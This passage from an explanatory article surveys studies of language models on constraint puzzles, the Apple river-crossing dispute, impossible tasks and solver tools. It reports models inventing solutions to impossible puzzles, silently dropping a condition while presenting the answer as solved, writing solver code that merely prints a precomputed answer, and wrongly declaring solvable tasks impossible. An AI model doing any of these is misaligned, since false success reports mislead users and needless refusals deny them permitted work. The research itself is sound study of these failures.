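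Even for the missing words, the evidence is only a correlation. Tuck and Verma inferred which words were unlikely from their spelling and did not measure the probabilities that the models gave them. Their list shows the worst cases, so they would need to compare these with similar words that the models did find to show that double letters are the problem. Many of the misses may instead reflect the Qwen3 models' poor overall performance. Twenty of the 28 combinations used these models, and even the best of those found only 23% of the accepted words.

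The study's result on reasoning is firmer because it compares the same models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of Qwen3's words that were on the list by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model, but added much less to the number of accepted words, so it seems to have helped mainly by removing wrong answers.

A small experiment supports the idea that a model can break a rule by continuing with what usually comes next. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a model of the same type as ChatGPT's on nothing but a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of new random boards. Given a board one move from the end, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than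 97%. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had hardly any examples that started so close to the end. Bhatia attributes the failure to this gap in the training data.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models with much broader training. The closest thing to a test is the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, in which GPT-5 did worse when random names replaced the familiar words. Showing that models also produce likely text instead of correct text would require varying how likely a forbidden answer is while keeping the rules the same, and counting how often the model gives that answer.

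## What happens when the puzzle has no solution?

If a puzzle's rules conflict, the right answer is that no solution exists. Some models now reliably recognise certain kinds of impossible request, but others usually make up a solution. In a travel-planning test from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of the impossible trips and named the right obstacle. In a test with logic formulas, Llama 3 70B wrongly answered that 80.0% of the impossible formulas had a solution.

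Researchers can also fail to notice that a puzzle is impossible. In June 2025, Apple tested several reasoning models on river-crossing puzzles and marked them as failing some that had no solution. The dispute that followed is still the best-known argument about whether such models can reason.

### The river-crossing puzzle

Several actors and their agents, one agent for each actor, want to cross a river in a small boat. The boat cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. With two pairs and a boat for two, five crossings are enough:

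1. Actor 2 and agent 2 cross.
2. Agent 2 returns.
3. Both agents cross.
4. Agent 1 returns.
5. Actor 1 and agent 1 cross.

Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces an equivalent version of the puzzle, about jealous husbands, to a collection from about 800 AD. She also says that the smallest boat that works has two places for up to three pairs, three places for four or five pairs, and four places for six or more.

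Three places in the boat are not enough for six pairs. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because otherwise they would be with somebody else's. Both banks then hold only complete pairs. The first crossing that leads to this situation brings at most three agents, so there are at most three pairs on the far bank. If all the agents there take the boat back, they are together on the near bank again and have gained nothing. Otherwise a complete pair must return, which leaves at most two pairs on the far bank. The next trip can bring one pair, which only restores the three, or all the agents still on the near bank at once. With five pairs, there can be as few as three agents left there, which is few enough for the boat, but with six pairs there are always at least four.

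With a fourth place in the boat, any number of pairs can cross. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip gets one more pair across. A hundred pairs can cross this way in 197 one-way trips.

### Apple's test and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. They collected 25 answers per model at each size and checked every move with a program. Accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles grew, which they interpreted as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. In the river-crossing puzzle, the boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for larger groups. The first version of the paper included groups of six or more pairs, which cannot cross in a three-person boat, so every answer to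 those puzzles was bound to fail.

Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment dated 10 June. Lawsen also argued there that models failed another puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, because the list of moves exceeded their output limits. In the revised comment, Lawsen acknowledges that an earlier version wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, and misstated the number of tokens per move. On the corrected figures, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs, yet most models failed before nine. Lawsen now suggests that the models chose to stop early.

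Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. In a later post, quoted by Kellogg (2025), Lawsen says the comment was meant as satire and admits to having "messed up", because it was apparently indistinguishable from serious submissions. The point about the boat doesn't depend on any of this, because it rests on a mathematical result that anyone can check.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study used nearly the same prompts, ran each case ten times and included only solvable cases. The model had little trouble with two-place and four-place boats, and reliably got 100 pairs across with four places. It did worst, and used the most tokens, when four or five pairs had to cross in a three-place boat.

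| Pairs | Places in the boat | Solvable? | Apple's models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Mostly failed | Little trouble |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | Yes | Failed | Lowest success rates |
| 6 or more | 3 | No | Counted as failures | Not tested |
| Up to 100 | 4 | Yes | Not tested | Little trouble |

In the 100-pair puzzle, the model only has to repeat one routine, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds. GPT-5 did well on large Spanner tasks for the same reason. No such routine exists for five pairs and a boat with three places, where the last three agents on the near bank have to fill the boat exactly. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that such tightly constrained cases are harder than much larger ones. However, they also describe cases with three places and more than five pairs as having more solutions, although their own condition rules these cases out.

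Apple's revised paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their main finding stands, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and the first illegal move typically came around the fourth. They do not call the larger puzzles unsolvable. They describe a boat with four places as "optimal" for those puzzles, although four is the minimum needed to solve them.

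### Which claims hold up?

Apple's reply is right about the models it tested, which usually broke the rules of a small, solvable puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat. But Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the same puzzle with little trouble, so the failure was not a general limit of reasoning models, even in 2025. The cases with six or more pairs don't measure planning ability, because they have no solution.

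Lawsen is right that those cases were impossible, but also claims that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" and gives no example of a model doing so. Apple's revised paper describes a filter that kept only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves. If Apple filtered the original six-pair answers in the same way, a reply that only called the puzzle impossible would have been excluded from the analysis instead of scoring zero. The remaining answers would all have been invented solutions, since they listed moves for a crossing that cannot be done. The published results don't show whether models scored zero for recognizing that the puzzle was impossible or for inventing solutions.

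A short program could have caught the mistake in advance. Six pairs and a boat have only 2^13 = 8,192 possible arrangements, few enough to search them all. Later work runs the same risk. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its definition of a water-jug puzzle states when the puzzle is solvable, but its definition of river crossing does not. The checker passes only a completed crossing, so it would fail a model that correctly said no crossing was possible.

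### Invented solutions

To test how models handle impossible puzzles, researchers need puzzles that are certain to have no solution. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes two ways to make them. In Game24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from a set of numbers. A program tries every expression and keeps the sets that can't make 24, such as 1, 1, 1 and 1. For mazes, a program blocks a junction that every route passes through, then searches the maze to confirm that no route is left.

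Logic formulas are another source of puzzles with no solution. A formula is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values meets every condition. On the difficult formulas in *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama 3 70B answered 52.6% of the satisfiable ones correctly but only 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. It claimed that a solution existed for 80.0% of the unsatisfiable formulas. This error occurred with all three prompts in the study, and more often with the two whose framing put pressure on the model.

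The paper suggests that the model may be trying out values and checking them, when the task calls for a proof by contradiction. This is plausible, but Llama 3 70B is an old model without long reasoning, so its 80.0% should not be taken as typical of models in late 2026.

A model can also appear to judge satisfiability well by always answering "satisfiable", because random formulas with few conditions per variable usually are. To expose such guessing, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, generated formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 conditions per variable, a range where most are satisfiable, and used a solver to keep only the unsatisfiable ones. This left 70 formulas for each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables.

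Showing a model why a puzzle is impossible can greatly reduce how often it invents a solution. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tests a system in which a model translates a problem into formal rules for a solver. If the rules conflict, the system shows the model a minimal set of conflicting rules. A weaker model invented solutions to 79% of the infeasible problems without this information and 7% with it. The benchmark has only 77 problems in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

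Models can support invented solutions with convincing arguments. In a task from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university mathematics, models had to construct a symmetrical Venn diagram from identical convex polygons. A known theorem rules this out for six or more polygons. One model offered a "small perturbation" argument that the diagram exists, and another model gave such an answer 0.9 out of 1.

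### Dropped conditions

A model may instead ignore one condition and solve the rest of the problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026) found this in recent Claude models. In one of its problems, a gauge value conflicts with the rest of the description. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 all gave answers that match the solution when the gauge value is ignored. The study classes such answers as "repairs" and finds that models can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

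A repair can be helpful if the model says what it changed. In the six-rule version of the seating puzzle, "Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan" keeps every rule except the last, which requires Dan to sit immediately left of Ana. The host can reconsider that rule if the model names it, but may not notice the problem until dinner if the model presents the order as a full solution.

A travel test shows a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TravelBench, which is built from real requests to a Chinese map service. It includes 100 requests that are unsolvable because the model lacks a necessary tool or piece of information, or because the user has not made a clear request, rather than because rules conflict. Each model had instructions to reply with a special tag as soon as it determined that it could not complete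 the request.

To select these requests, Cheng and colleagues asked three models to label a larger collection, and kept only requests that all three called unsolvable. The same three models then took the test:

| Model | Labelled unsolvable during selection | Flagged as unsolvable in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 100% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100% | 51.7% |

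The thinking version of Qwen3-235B had called all of these requests unsolvable when asked directly, but it flagged only about half of them when its job was to help the user. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counts only the first response, so a model that looked something up before giving up may have received no credit.

The scoring may also explain why thinking models tended to do worse than their non-thinking counterparts. Qwen3-235B without thinking flagged 80.0% of the unsolvable puzzles. Kimi K2 flagged 94.0% without thinking and 73.7% with it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly to follow instructions may be better at recognising unsolvable requests. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, is an exception at 83.7%. GPT-4.1 had the lowest score, 35.0%.

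### Correct refusals

The best recent results come from Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*. Their test has 800 trips, of which 267 are impossible for one of three reasons, with 89 trips for each:

- The traveller insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in the cities on the route.
- The trip needs a direct flight that nobody operates.
- The budget is lower than the cheapest possible cost.

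The models could search a database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. They got credit for an impossible trip only if they refused it and gave the right reason. For a possible trip, the plan had to pass every check, including checks for needs the traveller had not stated.

| Model | Impossible trips refused for the right reason | Possible trips planned perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.0% | 46.2% |
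| Kimi K2.5 | 93.6% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.8% | 0.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.2% | 0.4% |

Most models were far better at refusing impossible trips than at planning possible ones. Two of the three obstacles, a missing hotel and a missing flight, are fairly easy to find because a search for either returns nothing. The third, a budget that is too small, is more like a conflict between rules, since the model has to work out that even the cheapest combination costs too much. GPT-5.6 failed on about eight of the 267 impossible trips. Even if all eight were budget cases, it correctly identified 81 of the 89.

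On the impossible trips, Nova 2 Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B both scored below the 33.3% that a model would get by refusing every trip and always giving the same reason.

Each of these trips has a single, definite obstacle. A roster with thirty rules may be impossible only because of how five of them interact, which a database search will not reveal. GPT-5.6's 97.0% is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise an impossible roster.

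### Solvable puzzles called impossible

Models also make the opposite error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to prove logical theorems, and some answers wrongly claimed that the theorem was false. One answer gave a counterexample that assigned true or false to 13 variables. A real counterexample would make every premise true and the conclusion false. The model showed that its values made the conclusion false, but because the theorem is valid, those values must also make at least one premise false. The false claim of impossibility rested on an answer that broke this rule, and substituting the values into each premise would have exposed the error.

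In another case, the model wrote that a short proof was impossible because of "the extremely intricate web of the 24 premises". That describes the problem as difficult but gives no reason to think a short proof doesn't exist.

A model that misreads a rule can also run out of options in a puzzle that has a solution, if it rejects enough legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues published some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on the river crossing puzzle with two pairs. The model considered sending both actors across first, which is legal because both agents stay behind. It then treated the position as a problem, which the researchers marked as a "false violation alarm".

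Some models seem much more inclined than others to declare a task impossible. Vasileva classified the failures on one of her writing rules, which forbids a particular letter. In 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures (90%), the model declared the task impossible and used the forbidden letter while explaining why. The share was 92% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 19% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this only once in 288 failures and usually just broke the rule.

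Many of these refusals were probably mistaken, because Vasileva had discarded combinations of rules that contradict each other. But her filter does not guarantee that every remaining task was possible, so the figures are not a rate of false claims. Users can notice a mistaken refusal more easily than a text that breaks the rule without comment.

Neither travel test measures how often models wrongly refuse a solvable request. TravelBench told models about the special tag only for the unsolvable requests, so a model that used the tag whenever it was told about it would get a perfect score on that part and lose nothing elsewhere. *TREK* combines possible and impossible trips, but its main scores do not separate possible trips that a model refused from those it planned badly. DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 95.1% of the possible trips, and some of those failures may have been refusals. Its score of 91.0%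 on the impossible trips would be less impressive if it also refused many possible ones.

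## Does handing the puzzle to a solver remove the violations?

A solver never breaks a rule in its input, but the model writes that input and may get a rule wrong. Access to a solver therefore raises scores without removing all violations. In *MathConstraint*, a test from May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% of the puzzles on its own and 80.9% when it could run code and solvers. It submitted 40 invalid solutions without these tools and 44 with them.

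### How a solver can certify a wrong answer

To use a solver on the five-seat puzzle, a model would declare A, B, C, D and E as different whole numbers from 1 to 5 and write one condition for each rule. The solver would return A = 2, B = 3, C = 4, D = 5 and E = 1, and the model or a program would turn these values into the order Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan.

Suppose the model overlooks one word in rule 2, "Ben is immediately left of Chloe", and writes B < C instead of C = B + 1. Four orders now satisfy the conditions:

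- Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan
- Eva, Ana, Ben, Dan, Chloe
- Eva, Ben, Ana, Chloe, Dan
- Eva, Ben, Ana, Dan, Chloe

The solver may return any of these orders, but only the top one is right. The other three put somebody between Ben and Chloe. The solver would still correctly report success, because all four orders satisfy every condition it received.

A translation can also be too strict. If the model writes "Ana is not at an end" as A = 3, no order satisfies all the constraints, and the solver reports that the puzzle is impossible even though it has a solution.

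Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025) describe a partial safeguard in *Logic.py* but did not build it. When a translation is too loose, the solver can often find a second solution, and the system could report this to the model. This would expose B < C, since the real puzzle has only one solution. It would not expose a reversed rule such as B = C + 1, which puts Ben immediately to the right of Chloe, because exactly one order remains: Eva, Chloe, Ben, Ana, Dan. The safeguard is also less useful for rosters and timetables, which usually have many feasible answers.

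### MathConstraint with and without tools

*MathConstraint* has 329 puzzles of 39 types. In one type, the model has to arrange golfers into groups over several weeks so that no two play together twice. In another, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Some of the puzzles have no solution, so the model must either solve the puzzle or say that it can't be solved.

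Pati and colleagues check a solution by adding its values to the original formal puzzle as constraints and running the solver again. If the solver finds no contradiction, they count the solution as correct, even if it differs from the recorded one.

Twelve models attempted the puzzles with and without tools. The tools were a Python environment with several standard solvers, which a model could call in up to eight rounds. Models with tools did not always use a solver. Simple loops that try out possibilities made up 47% of GPT-5.5's Python calls and 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

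| Model | Correct, no tools | Correct, with tools | Invalid solutions, no tools → with tools | Cut off by length limit, no tools → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 40 → 44 | 55 → 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 47 → 44 | 128 → 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 51 → 44 | 31 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 175 → 70 | 16 → 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 32 → 55 | 1 → 0 |
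| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 169 → 83 | 5 → 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 32 → 32 | 135 → 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% | 27 → 70 | 0 → 0 |

Pati and colleagues call the top six models the frontier group. Tools raised the group's average from 43.8% to 71.8%, but the reasons differ between models. GPT-5.5 gained 46 correct answers, and 45 fewer of its answers were cut off. Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern. Tools helped these two models mainly by saving space that long working would have taken up. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised their no-tool scores and made the gain smaller.

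Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, and most of its errors were invalid solutions. Access to tools cut these from 175 to 70, so in this case code replaced missing reasoning and prevented many violations.

Some of the invalid solutions may not be real violations. One type of puzzle asks for an order of the numbers from 0 upwards in which the gaps between neighbours are all different. A zigzag pattern, such as 0, 7, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4, works at any length. Yet nine of the 12 models, including the four best, used tools and solved exactly one of the five puzzles of this type. It is hard to believe that they could not find a solution with Python, so the checker may have applied a requirement that the prompt did not make clear.

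The open models gained less on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, while Kimi K2.6 rose from 35.9% to 59.9%. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 8.5% to 31.9%, mostly by calling puzzles impossible. With tools, it gave that answer for about 80% of all the puzzles. It correctly identified 96% of the unsatisfiable ones but gave a valid solution to only 4% of the satisfiable ones. A model that called every puzzle impossible would score 30.7%.

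With tools, GPT-5.5 also cost less ($0.15 per puzzle instead of $0.28) and took about half as long, but Sonnet's cost rose from $0.07 to $0.17.

### Knowing that a solution exists

A model can be right that a puzzle has a solution and still fail to produce one. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap, where a witness is a solution that proves the claim. Without tools, Sonnet 4.6 was right about whether a solution existed for 72.0% of the puzzles, but its complete answer was correct for only 18.5%, a gap of 53.5 percentage points.

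They conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one. Sonnet's figures are weak evidence for this, because 69.3% of the puzzles are satisfiable, so always answering "yes" would score almost as high as Sonnet's 72.0%. Sonnet recognised only 17% of the unsatisfiable puzzles, so it was mostly answering "yes". GPT-5.5 is a better example because it recognised 77% of the unsatisfiable puzzles without tools, and its gap was 12.2 points.

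With tools, Sonnet's gap shrank to 21.3 points. GPT-5.5's grew slightly, to 13.3.

Tools also helped five of the six frontier models to recognise more of the unsatisfiable puzzles:

| Model | Unsatisfiable puzzles recognised, no tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 95% |
| Grok 4.20 | 93% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 80% |
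| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 79% |

This is expected, since a solver can prove that no solution exists. But the models didn't have to give a proof, so a correct guess scored just as well. This makes Grok's 93% without tools less impressive. Without tools, Grok also declared at least 94 of the 228 satisfiable puzzles impossible. With tools, it still did so for at least 31.

### Fewer rounds and harder puzzles

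Most successful runs took several attempts at writing, fixing and running a program. To estimate the effect of a smaller budget, Pati and colleagues counted only the correct answers that the recorded runs had reached within a given number of rounds.

| Model | No tools | Within 2 rounds | Within 4 rounds | Within 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 41.0% | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
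| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 6.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 4.9% | 28.0% | 62.3% |

Sonnet's score fell 37 points when the budget dropped from eight rounds to four, and GPT-5.5 did worse with four rounds than with no tools. However, the models were not told how many rounds they had. A model told that it had four might explore less and submit sooner, so the four-round scores are lower bounds.

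The scores also depend on how the puzzles were chosen, because a candidate entered the set only if at least one of the six frontier models failed it. Puzzles that all six solved are therefore missing, so 66.9% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 solves such puzzles in general. The filter also puts the six at a disadvantage against the other six models, whose failures did not influence the selection. On an easier set of 266 puzzles, the frontier group scored between 72.6% and 87.6% without tools and between 87.2% and 91.7% with them. Those puzzles also differ in size, so the filter explains only part of the difference in scores.

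### Solver code for schedules

The results for scheduling are less favourable. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma also had nine models write solver programs for 470 of their problems. They ran each program and checked the schedule it printed. The table compares these results with direct answers to the same problems.

| Model | Feasible, direct answer | Feasible, solver code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 39.6% |
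| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | 0.6% |

Three models improved and six got worse, and the average rose only slightly, from 16.5% to 17.4%. The effect also depended on the type of problem. With the solver, GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 feasible job-shop schedules out of 100. It produced no feasible rosters for the 80 smaller nurse problems with or without the solver, and its feasibility rate on the competition rosters fell from 56.5% to 44.9%.

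GPT-5.5 was not among these nine models, but the same researchers included it in a later study. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, compared direct answers with solver code from 13 models on 300 job-shop and project-scheduling problems. The prompt for solver code included a guide to CP-SAT, Google's solver, with advice on writing each kind of constraint.

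Ten of the 13 models improved with a solver. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 4.7% to 56.7%. GPT-5.5 went from 57.0% to 53.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The best result with a solver was no better than the best without one.

When GPT-5.5 wrote solver code, only 5.0% of its attempts crashed or otherwise gave nothing to score. In a further 41.7%, the program ran but produced a schedule that broke a rule or no solution at all. CP-SAT does not return a schedule that violates the constraints it is given, so where a schedule broke a rule, the program must have given CP-SAT the wrong constraints or data, or printed the result incorrectly. Search is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the broken rules.

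The solver did improve the quality of the feasible schedules. Half of the feasible schedules that GPT-5.5 gave directly were at least 36.7% longer than the best known schedule. With solver code, at least half matched the best known schedule, although the two sets of feasible schedules did not cover exactly the same problems.

### What a restricted language adds

A model that writes general solver code can make many mistakes, because it has to declare variables, set their ranges and call the right functions, none of which appears in the puzzle. A restricted language has only a few kinds of statement, and a fixed program converts them into solver code.

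In *Logic.py*, the model first describes the form of the answer, for example six houses that each have a name, a drink and a pet. It can mark a property as unique, which adds the background rule that no two houses share a value for that property. It then writes a function that tests whether a proposed solution obeys each clue. The system turns this test into a search problem and passes it to a solver, so the model never has to look for the solution itself.

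With this system, Llama 3.1 70B solved 91.4% of the *ZebraLogic* grids in February 2025, compared with 24.9% when it answered directly. The best direct score that Kesseli and colleagues list is 71.4%, for OpenAI's o1-preview. Llama's gain is far too large to be chance, but the researchers did not test Llama with ordinary solver code, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language and how much from the solver. The system also restarted whenever the code was invalid or the rules were contradictory, so it could make several attempts at a puzzle.

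The scheduling study separates the two effects. Sharma and Sharma designed a language called SDDL with seven kinds of statement. To say that task A must finish before task B starts, the model writes `before("a", "b")`. A compiler then converts the SDDL into instructions for CP-SAT, adding the condition that B starts no earlier than A ends. The language also has separate forms for a machine that handles one job at a time, a pool of workers that several tasks can share, and a budget that tasks use up. A model writing general code can easily confuse these.

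They tested four fairly small models, all with the same solver:

| Model | Direct answer | General solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.3% | 3.7% | 23.3% |
| Magistral Small | 1.3% | 2.7% | 15.0% |

With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B came close to the best results of much larger models. Much of its gain came from having more programs that ran. With general solver code, 62.7% of its attempts produced nothing to score, compared with 16.0% with SDDL. Among the remaining attempts, the feasible share rose only from about 58% to 66%. Larger models' programs crash less often, so those models may gain less from SDDL, but the study did not test any with it.

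The remaining errors were mostly translation errors. Sharma and Sharma sampled 40 failed SDDL programs and identified the cause in 36. In 19 of these, the model included every task but left out or garbled some of the rules about which task comes first. One program got all 32 tasks, all four resources and every duration right but left out two `before` statements. The compiler rejects statements with bad syntax but cannot detect missing ones, so the solver finds a good schedule for a project with fewer rules than the original.

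Other errors involved names. One problem had both "Waste Removal Planning" and "North Waste Removal Planning". The model declared only the second but used the first in a rule. This program crashed, so the mistake was at least visible.

### Models that solve the puzzle before translating it

The division of labour also fails when the model does the solver's work itself. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined what reasoning models write before they produce a program. They gave three open models 100 problems of each of four kinds: calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings, logic grids and Blocksworld. They told the models to translate each problem and let the program solve it.

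Another language model then labelled whether each paragraph of the written reasoning tried out, assigned or ruled out values. Its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs. Such attempts to solve the problem appeared in 85% of the 2,000 pieces of reasoning and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In most cases, the tested model reached a complete answer before writing the program. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude were not in the study because their full reasoning is not available.

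Usually this only wastes effort, because the program then searches for the answer independently. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the earlier answer, and the worst 47 just printed it. Forty of those 47 were written by gpt-oss-120b for the meeting-planning task in Python.

A program that just prints a ready-made answer doesn't have the solver's guarantee. Its output looks exactly like the result of a search when the answer is right, but the program repeats any error in the answer. Amonkar and colleagues found 19 such programs where the model's own answer was wrong, and all 19 failed. Of the 84 programs that searched independently when the model's own answer was wrong, 32% found a correct one.

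However, 37 of the 84 independent programs gave the same wrong answer as the model's reasoning. The labelling may have missed some subtle copying. Another likely cause is that the model misread a rule and applied the misreading in both its reasoning and its code. A match between the two is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Tokens spent on solving fell by 97% when Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in the calendar and meeting problems with labels such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance, although gpt-oss-120b's success rate on meetings in Python rose from 66% to 82%. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its rules, and it does not prevent mistranslation,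 since a model that never sees the names Ben and Chloe can still write "left of" where the rule says "immediately left of".

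## Can a language model detect a broken rule, and does it act on what it finds?

Language models often detect a broken rule when asked to check an answer, but may still give that answer when asked to solve the puzzle. In a September 2026 experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 rule-breaking answers it was asked to judge. When it received the same answers as suggestions while solving the puzzles, it repeated every one.

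The model could write out its working when judging the answers but not when solving the puzzles, so the result is weaker evidence about careful reasoning than it appears.

### Finding, judging and using an answer

If a mistranslated rule leads a solver to return the wrong order for the five-seat puzzle, the model can still catch the mistake before it replies by checking the order against the original rules. If it detects the violation, it has to look for another order or tell the user.

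A model may be able to judge whether a seating follows the rules even if it cannot find one that does. But even a model that judges well may not use that ability when it writes its answer.

Early work on self-checking found that GPT-4 judged its own answers poorly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4 colour networks so that linked points differed, criticise its own colourings and try again. It solved fewer puzzles this way than with a single attempt, partly because it rejected nearly all of its correct colourings. Results improved when a program did the checking, and most of the gain remained when the researchers asked GPT-4 to try again without explaining the error. GPT-4 is older than the first reasoning models, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

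### An experiment with logic formulas

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured finding, judging and using separately. Their main rule-based puzzle was 3-SAT, a type of logic formula in which each rule, called a clause, offers three conditions and at least one of them must hold. In this small example, each variable stands for whether a guest comes to dinner:

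- Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Chloe stays away.
- Ana stays away, or Chloe comes, or Dan comes.
- Ben stays away, or Chloe stays away, or Dan stays away.

If all four guests come, the last clause fails because none of its conditions holds. If only Dan stays away, all three clauses hold.

The formulas in the experiment had 8 to 14 variables and 16 to 84 clauses. In one published example with 8 variables, 20 of the 256 assignments satisfy all 16 clauses. The model received an assignment that breaks two clauses. Changing the eighth variable would repair both but break another, and the nearest valid assignment differs in three variables. Checking this assignment is much easier than repairing it.

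In the main test, a model received a formula and a rule-breaking assignment, which came from either the user or a solver tool. The model had to reply with only a truth value for every variable. Twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families each did this 236,820 times. The largest had 70 billion parameters.

The models repeated the rule-breaking assignment in 93% to 100% of trials. They could have given a different one, and most of the formulas had several valid assignments. But in 2.84 million trials, the twelve models together gave a valid assignment of their own only 939 times. Ministral-14B gave 779 of these. It changed the supplied assignment more often than any other model, but about 95% of the time its replacement also broke a rule.

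Kawada and Kellis also had each model judge 2,287 of the rule-breaking assignments in isolation. In one version, the model gave only a verdict. In the other, it could check the clauses first, writing up to 4,096 tokens. The right-hand column shows how often a model repeated an assignment in the main test after rejecting it in the second version.

| Model | Rejected, bare verdict | Rejected, with working | Repeated after rejection with working |
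|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Ministral-14B | 0.3% | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Ministral-3B | 99.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 72.8% | 95.7% |

Some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, gave very different verdicts when they wrote out their working, but this did not change what they then did in the main test, where they had no access to that working.

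### How much do the rejections show?

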